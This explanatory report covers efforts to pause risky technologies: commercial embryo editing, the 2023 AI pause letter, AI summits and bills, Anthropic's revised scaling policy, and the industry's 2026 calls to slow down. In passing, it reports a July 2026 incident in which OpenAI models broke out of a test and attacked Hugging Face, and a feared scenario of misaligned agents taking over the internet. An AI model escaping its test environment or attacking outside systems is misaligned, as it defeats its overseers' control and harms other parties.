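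A dozen American births a year would not repay much investment, so these companies will probably want a wider market. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, told Undark that if editing proved safe, it could help couples who produce too few embryos to discard any. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded another company, Nucleostream, argued that disease offers almost no reason to edit embryos and that most people in the room wanted a smarter baby. Intelligence depends on many genes as well as upbringing, so editing for it may not be possible for a long time, but a company could sell the service before it worked.

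By contrast, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents the established gene-therapy industry, joined two scientific societies in May 2025 in calling for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They also sought stronger national bans, no funding or academic credit for unapproved work, and restricted access to equipment and materials. The statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. The three bodies repeated their call that November in response to the new companies (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

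The alliance's safety arguments are sound, but its members also have a commercial interest in a moratorium. Most of them develop treatments for patients who are already alive, and the alliance warned in its statement that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. A moratorium would cost these companies almost nothing and would protect them from a scandal. Because there are financial reasons to support restraint as well as to oppose it, the restraint is sturdier than it would be if it relied on scientists' good intentions alone.

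So far the new investors have not broken the restraint. No company has announced a pregnancy, and Origin Genomics promises in its launch statement to work only in the United States and within the law. Preventive and its rivals could make far more from a legal product than from a secret one, so they have reason to wait for approval and to lobby for it. Manhattan Genomics said before it closed that it wanted the rider revised.

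The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) that Tie has also suggested getting around the federal bar through state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. This looks unpromising, because many of these laws require a drug to have passed an initial safety trial, which the rider prevents, and a state cannot waive federal drug law.

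Going abroad is more plausible. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and thought a well-funded effort could do it in 12 to 24 months, but the three bodies that called for the moratorium expect the safety research alone to take much more than a decade. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries that Baylis and colleagues listed as having a ban with exceptions.

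John Zhang, a New York doctor, has already taken this route with a related technique, mitochondrial replacement, which combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from an egg donor. Britain allows the technique under licence, but the FDA treats it as covered by the rider. In 2015, shortly before Congress passed the rider, Zhang made an embryo this way and had it transferred to the mother in Mexico. A boy was born the following April. The FDA wrote to Zhang in 2017, objecting to the export of the embryo and to advertisements for the procedure, but it did not prosecute.

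## The AI pause letter and its aftermath, March 2023 to June 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but none agreed. ChatGPT already had an estimated 100 million users, whereas nobody was selling heritable gene editing when scientists asked for a halt to it in 2015. In the three years after the letter, governments mostly adopted declarations and reporting duties, and the United States repealed its main reporting duty after less than 15 months. Anthropic, which makes Claude, promised in September 2023 to pause under certain conditions, but it dropped the promise in February 2026.

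### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

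The signatories proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking that developers followed them. The rules were supposed to ensure that any system meeting them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. For the longer term, the signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research. They cited human cloning, germline editing and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had already paused, although the US had ended its funding pause on gain-of-function research more than five years earlier.

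The letter's request was imprecise. "At least" six months set a minimum but no end date, whereas the biologists who paused in 1974 expected a conference to take up the question early the next year. The letter also didn't define "more powerful" than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run, so that the pause could apply above some threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4, so in March 2023 a rival that wanted to stay below it could only have guessed what it was. Outside researchers later estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

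### Who signed and what the laboratories did

More than 1,000 people signed at first, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised the institute's staff on the text. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures. The early list was unreliable because someone shared the letter on social media before its release and people maliciously added false names.

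The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta did not sign the March 2023 letter, and most of those who did sign were asking others to stop. The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 were among those who would have to observe it.

Musk was a partial exception. He had registered an AI company, xAI, in March 2023. In June he told a technology conference in France, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," and said he had wanted his view on the record (Fortune, 2023). He launched xAI in July as a competitor to OpenAI.

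Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have stayed within the letter's limit for much of the six months without agreeing to it, because a new generation of models takes so long to prepare. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival to GPT-4. No government imposed the moratorium that the letter had called for if the labs did not pause.

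On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement called for no specific action. Since the heads of the three companies were willing to call extinction a risk, they probably objected less to the letter's description of the danger than to what they would lose by stopping.

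### The objections of 2023

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the letter divided AI's critics as well as the industry. The letter's first footnote cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Gebru and others then objected that the letter dwelt on imagined futures and neglected harms AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short and called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

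In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate about pausing AI, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in *Pause For Thought*. All the participants considered AI dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

Their main complaint was that the letter had no good plan for the time it would gain. Companies generally need more than six months to prepare before training their next big model, so the pause might not delay anything, and everyone would end it roughly where they had started. The institute had replied in its FAQs that competing laboratories could use the time to coordinate. It conceded that its wider programme would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would direct political will towards it. That hope is reasonable, but it is a political argument for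 the pause and does little to show that the six months themselves would make AI safer.

Critics also argued that a pause could make progress more sudden, because of what they called a compute overhang. Laboratories would stop training large models, but chipmakers would keep improving their chips. Once the pause ended, every laboratory could jump to a much larger model, and researchers would lose the chance to find faults in intermediate models.

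The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. The performance of AI chips per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 15% more computing power after six months and 16 times as much after ten years. Budgets were also rising, and the compute used in the largest training runs was roughly quadrupling each year. If that trend had continued, the largest runs after a six-month pause could have used about twice as much compute as those before it. A doubling is small by the industry's standards, since by outside estimates GPT-4 took more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. The overhang argument is therefore weak against the pause in the letter, though it is a serious objection to one that lasts many years.

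A third worry was that careful developers would fall behind. The companies most concerned about safety would be the most likely to comply, and American laboratories might stop while Chinese ones continued. The institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up. Events mostly support this, since the first rivals to match GPT-4 did so about nine months to a year after its release. But by the same reasoning, six months was probably too short for safety researchers to make much progress.

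Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed any pause, argued that longer and stricter versions would fail in other ways. Developers in participating countries could secretly train models on hardware abroad, and the least cautious researchers would take jobs with companies outside the agreement. She also argued that firms would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and that safety researchers, who learn most from advanced models, would have none to study. Matthew Barnett, another participant, feared that a pause might be hard to end, because governments have kept some supposedly temporary bans for decades.

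David Manheim, who wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short. He cited the agreements against ozone-destroying chemicals and the bans on human cloning. The ozone agreements are a much better example because chemical companies gave up a profitable product, although they had substitutes to sell. After the debate, Manheim conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

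Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause, in which the leading laboratory would stop just before it built something dangerous and resume before its rivals caught up. A laboratory with a two-year lead could stop for almost two years. Pausing that late answers the complaint about wasted time, because researchers would have the most advanced models to work on. But the laboratory might not know how close it was to the danger or how far ahead it was of its rivals, and it would need to know both to time the pause.

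### Bletchley, Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, dismissed these promises as "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). He thought a British summit on frontier AI was the best remaining chance of slowing development, and he considered it critical that China play a leading role.

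On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Getting the United States and China to sign the same text on AI risk was an achievement, but the Bletchley Declaration set no limits. The signatories agreed to study the risks and meet again. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, and these institutes tested new models with the developers' consent.

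President Biden went somewhat further in an executive order on 30 October. Using a 1950 law on defence production, he required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

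The order's reporting requirement was close to the tracking of computing power that the letter had requested, and it gave officials information they would need to enforce a cap. But a developer that filed its reports could train any model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Outside estimates suggest that nobody had released a model above the main threshold by then.

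Companies came closest to accepting a pause at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks that would name the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. On paper, this pledge was stronger than the 2023 letter because it had no time limit and covered development as well as release. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether its models had reached it, and no government could enforce the pledge.

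### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the closest any American state had come to a binding limit on frontier AI. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance each year from 2026.

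Like New York's first RAISE Act, the bill prohibited releasing dangerous models but not training them. In the worst cases, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His point about size is fair, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is unlikely to have decided the veto. SB 53 leaves out the vetoed bill's ban on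 unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits.

### Paris and the Senate vote

By the time governments met in Paris in February 2025, many had lost interest in catastrophic risk. France called the meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave much of the agenda to investment and public benefits. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and contained too little about national security.

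In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have placed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators rewrote the clause to make it a condition of some federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. If the clause had stayed, the later laws in California, New York and Illinois might have been impossible to pass, or at least to enforce.

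The vote does not show that senators supported limiting frontier AI. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed removing the clause, was mainly concerned with protecting children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Other senators objected to taking power from the states. The coalition was broad because its members did not have to agree on what the states should do with the power they kept.

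### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a broader demand in a new statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

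The signers were more politically varied than in 2023. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute's website now shows 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

The statement avoided several weaknesses of the 2023 letter. It would not expire after six months, and it left alone the models that people already used. But it did not explain how a regulator would tell that a training run was going to produce superintelligence. It also did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached consensus or the public had been won over. The organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit had left the same question unanswered.

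No government adopted the prohibition. A month earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Neither OpenAI nor Meta, which had set up a division named after superintelligence that summer, changed its plans.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Because nobody could force the AI laboratories to stop, much depended on their voluntary commitments. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause requested in the letter would have ended. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2.

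A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic would then need security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's parameters, and could not release the model until expert testers had tried and failed to get help with catastrophic misuse from it. Whenever its safeguards fell behind, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

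Anthropic said in a footnote that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It later wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always let the company loosen its restrictions under some conditions. Williams and Freund trace the history of this exception in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version of the policy limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened it to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

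Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing level 3 protections, publish its own safety goals, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The stricter safeguards for more capable models are now mostly recommendations. For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what its rivals are doing.

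| Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate and... | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| no rival is close behind | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| at least one close rival is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No duty to delay |

The last row matters most because several companies have been close together at the frontier for years and do not all take equal care. Anthropic may still choose to pause in that situation, as any company may without putting it in writing. Anthropic's list of revisions notes that version 3.1, from April 2026, made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

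### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. Slashdot reported that the board approved the change unanimously.

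Anthropic (2026) added that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that better models are available before they finish. Anthropic had responded by applying level 3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

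Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, gave the further reason that the old rule discouraged Anthropic from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a ruinously expensive pause.

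These are good reasons to think the old rule would not have worked, but they explain less well why it changed when it did. The risk of falling behind careless rivals was just as visible in 2023, but regulation had since come to seem less likely. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would lead governments to impose similar duties on everyone, and by 2026 it described the political climate as "anti-regulatory".

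### The charge of a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, set out the critics' case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not have kept its promise than to break it quietly later. But people had relied on the promise, some when deciding whether to support the company. He also argues that breaking it makes future agreements harder, among laboratories and with governments.

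Anthropic's defenders point out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Mowshowitz responds by citing what Anthropic employees said at the time. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out later.

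Habryka also thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he argues that the company should face consequences for having made the promise. That seems right, because Anthropic gained trust from a commitment that many people understood as firm, and it did little to correct them.

Mowshowitz also argues persuasively that the change does more than make an old exception more prominent. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a danger threshold first, or was about to, and its own model would add little to the risk. Under the new version, it can be the first to cross if it has close competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the pledge it and 15 other companies made in Seoul.

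Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value the new risk reports, which cover some models used only internally. But they worry that other developers will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also say that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and that a company that believes only collective action can work should be lobbying harder for regulation.

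The old promise had some effect. Anthropic says it forced the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and 11 other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks. The promise seems to have worked where the safeguard was difficult but manageable. Anthropic never had to choose between the promise and its competitive position, because it rewrote the policy first. California's SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework.

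### Whether the letter changed the debate

In September 2023, Axios expressed the common view that the pause letter's organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. The first part of that view is easy to support, since no laboratory agreed to pause, no government imposed a moratorium, and developers went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4.

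Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has described the aim differently. He told Semafor (*Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*) that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He may well have hoped for that from the start, but he said it six months after the letter, when the pause had already failed. It is fairer to judge the letter by its text, and its first line calls for a pause.

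Some direct evidence supports the claim that the pause letter changed the debate. In April 2023 a group of European lawmakers working on the AI Act responded with their own letter, saying they shared some of its concerns and asking for a world summit on AI. Britain called one within two months. Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, became head of the government taskforce that grew into Britain's AI safety institute. Biden's order then required the kind of reporting on large models and computing clusters that the signatories had wanted.

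Much of the political response might have happened without the letter. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many people, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, which also drew wide attention. The letter probably brought the political response forward by some months and made talk of slowing AI development more respectable. Its influence on governments faded quickly, as the Paris summit and the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI showed.

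## The industry's own call to slow down, July to December 2026

Most signers of the 2023 pause letter were asking others to stop. In the second half of 2026, the call came from inside the AI companies, first from more than a thousand employees and then from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. By early December, nobody had adopted a rule limiting what a company may train, though two companies had let in outside evaluators, six had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

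| Date in 2026 | Request | Result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees ask the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI | No such programme announced with the companies' later accord | None |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei asks companies to admit evaluators and governments to coordinate | Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators | Company promises |
| 24 September | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discuss AI | A dialogue and an incident channel | Sets no limit on either country |
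| 29 September | The White House asks companies for safety controls | Six companies sign an accord | None |
| 19 November | Leaders discuss AI in Shenzhen | Reported "minimum guardrails"; Trump rejects global rules | None |
| 30 November | Amodei asks for a US law based on five principles | Democrats promise to make AI regulation a priority | None so far |
| 30 November | Britain asks other countries to keep AI under human control | A plan to negotiate a compact in 2027 | None so far |
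| Early December | A US agency reportedly asks two companies to pause cryptography research | The companies restrict access to their findings but announce no pause | A request |

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

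The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down. The request was modest, because they wanted the option of slowing down and the statement did not commit anyone to using it. None of them had to change a training schedule, which probably helps explain why so many senior people could sign.

Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

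The heads of three leading laboratories were also moving closer together on regulation. That month Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role.

### Amodei's three steps

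On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees' statement by calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

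Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
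2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic, which adopted it unilaterally and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. In October the company reported in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Embedded evaluators do not themselves slow development, but they can find out whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, so later limits may well depend on them.

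Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, an idea he thinks "made little sense back then". The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show much more of what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

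This is a good argument against the six-month pause, and critics made a similar one at the time. It is weaker against the rest of the 2023 letter, which also asked for outside auditors, new regulators and tracking of computing power. Governments could have begun building those institutions without a dangerous model to study. When the employees complained in July 2026 that the tools for slowing AI did not exist, they were partly complaining that nobody had built them in the previous three years.

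Altman replied within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. In a post quoted in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

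Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Altman had promised to match the first step, but Musk had promised nothing, so the apparent agreement among the three rivals was weaker than the headlines suggested.

### The president's answer

Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position since.

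Trump was more willing to talk to China than this suggests. When he hosted Xi Jinping on 24 September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei later applauded the channel. Like the launch notices under the Hague Code, it can prevent misunderstandings but sets no limits. Civil society groups called for a global moratorium, and AI came up in speeches at the United Nations, but no government adopted one.

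On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

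- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

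A company could satisfy all four measures while training models as fast as it liked. The accord comes closest to Amodei's first step, because it calls for an outside evaluator, but it has nothing like the limits on the rate of progress in his second. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

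### The case for voluntary measures

The administration mainly argues that the American lead over China will shrink if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't. Trump thinks that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage. He also considers the worst predictions false, in which case a slowdown would have drawbacks and no benefit. The administration also argues that the companies know their own systems best and have now accepted responsibility for them, and that Congress can still pass a law if that fails.

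Voluntary measures have the advantage of speed. Six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, whereas New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. The companies can also revise a voluntary standard quickly when a new kind of failure appears.

But the argument relies heavily on companies keeping promises that come to hurt their own interests. Only seven months earlier, Anthropic had rewritten its own promise to pause, largely because its competitors had made no equivalent one. The China argument is stronger, although it applies mostly to a long slowdown by the United States alone. Amodei answers that the United States can exercise some caution at home without losing its lead if it also denies China advanced chips, remote access to data centres and stolen model parameters. Whether that would preserve the lead depends on how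 well the controls work.

### The antitrust problem

Without government limits, the companies could in principle have agreed among themselves to slow down, but American law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal among competitors to hold back their products is close to the standard example of such an agreement. Good intentions are a poor defence, as an engineers' society found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

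Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had already agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

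The plaintiffs' case looks difficult because publicly saying that everyone should slow down is not the same as agreeing to do so, and Musk's three words are little evidence of an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing training schedules with one another.

The companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some of the administration's opponents were just as suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

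Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks the debate exaggerates the obstacle posed by antitrust law. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies can already do a good deal of collective safety work through existing legal routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Sharing test methods or incident reports is much easier to defend than agreeing on how fast to improve a product. So antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on pace, but it doesn't excuse a failure to cooperate on safety. It doesn't prevent a statutory limit either, because competitors may lobby together for a law and obeying one is not a conspiracy.

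### November's statements and summits

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, from The Next Web, reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, nearly as many as the employees' statement had.

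The statement had no legal effect. Amodei's company was calling the loudest for restraint while also among the leaders in frontier development, so even people who agreed with his warning could distrust him.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, leaders reportedly discussed "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump rejected global rules. Guardrails that each country writes and enforces for itself could still be useful, but they would not give either country a way to check the other.

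Britain wants to try again with a larger group. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Under the plan, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

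The plan leaves open how a country would show that humans were in control, and a G20 agreement would bind nobody unless governments wrote it into a treaty or their own laws. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A bill that Parliament could pass on its own would then have to wait for a compact that needs the support of other governments, including Trump's.

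### Five principles for a law

Also on 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), this time addressed largely to legislators. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. Amodei repeated that a pause in AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are large. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

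Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants a federal law to contain:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
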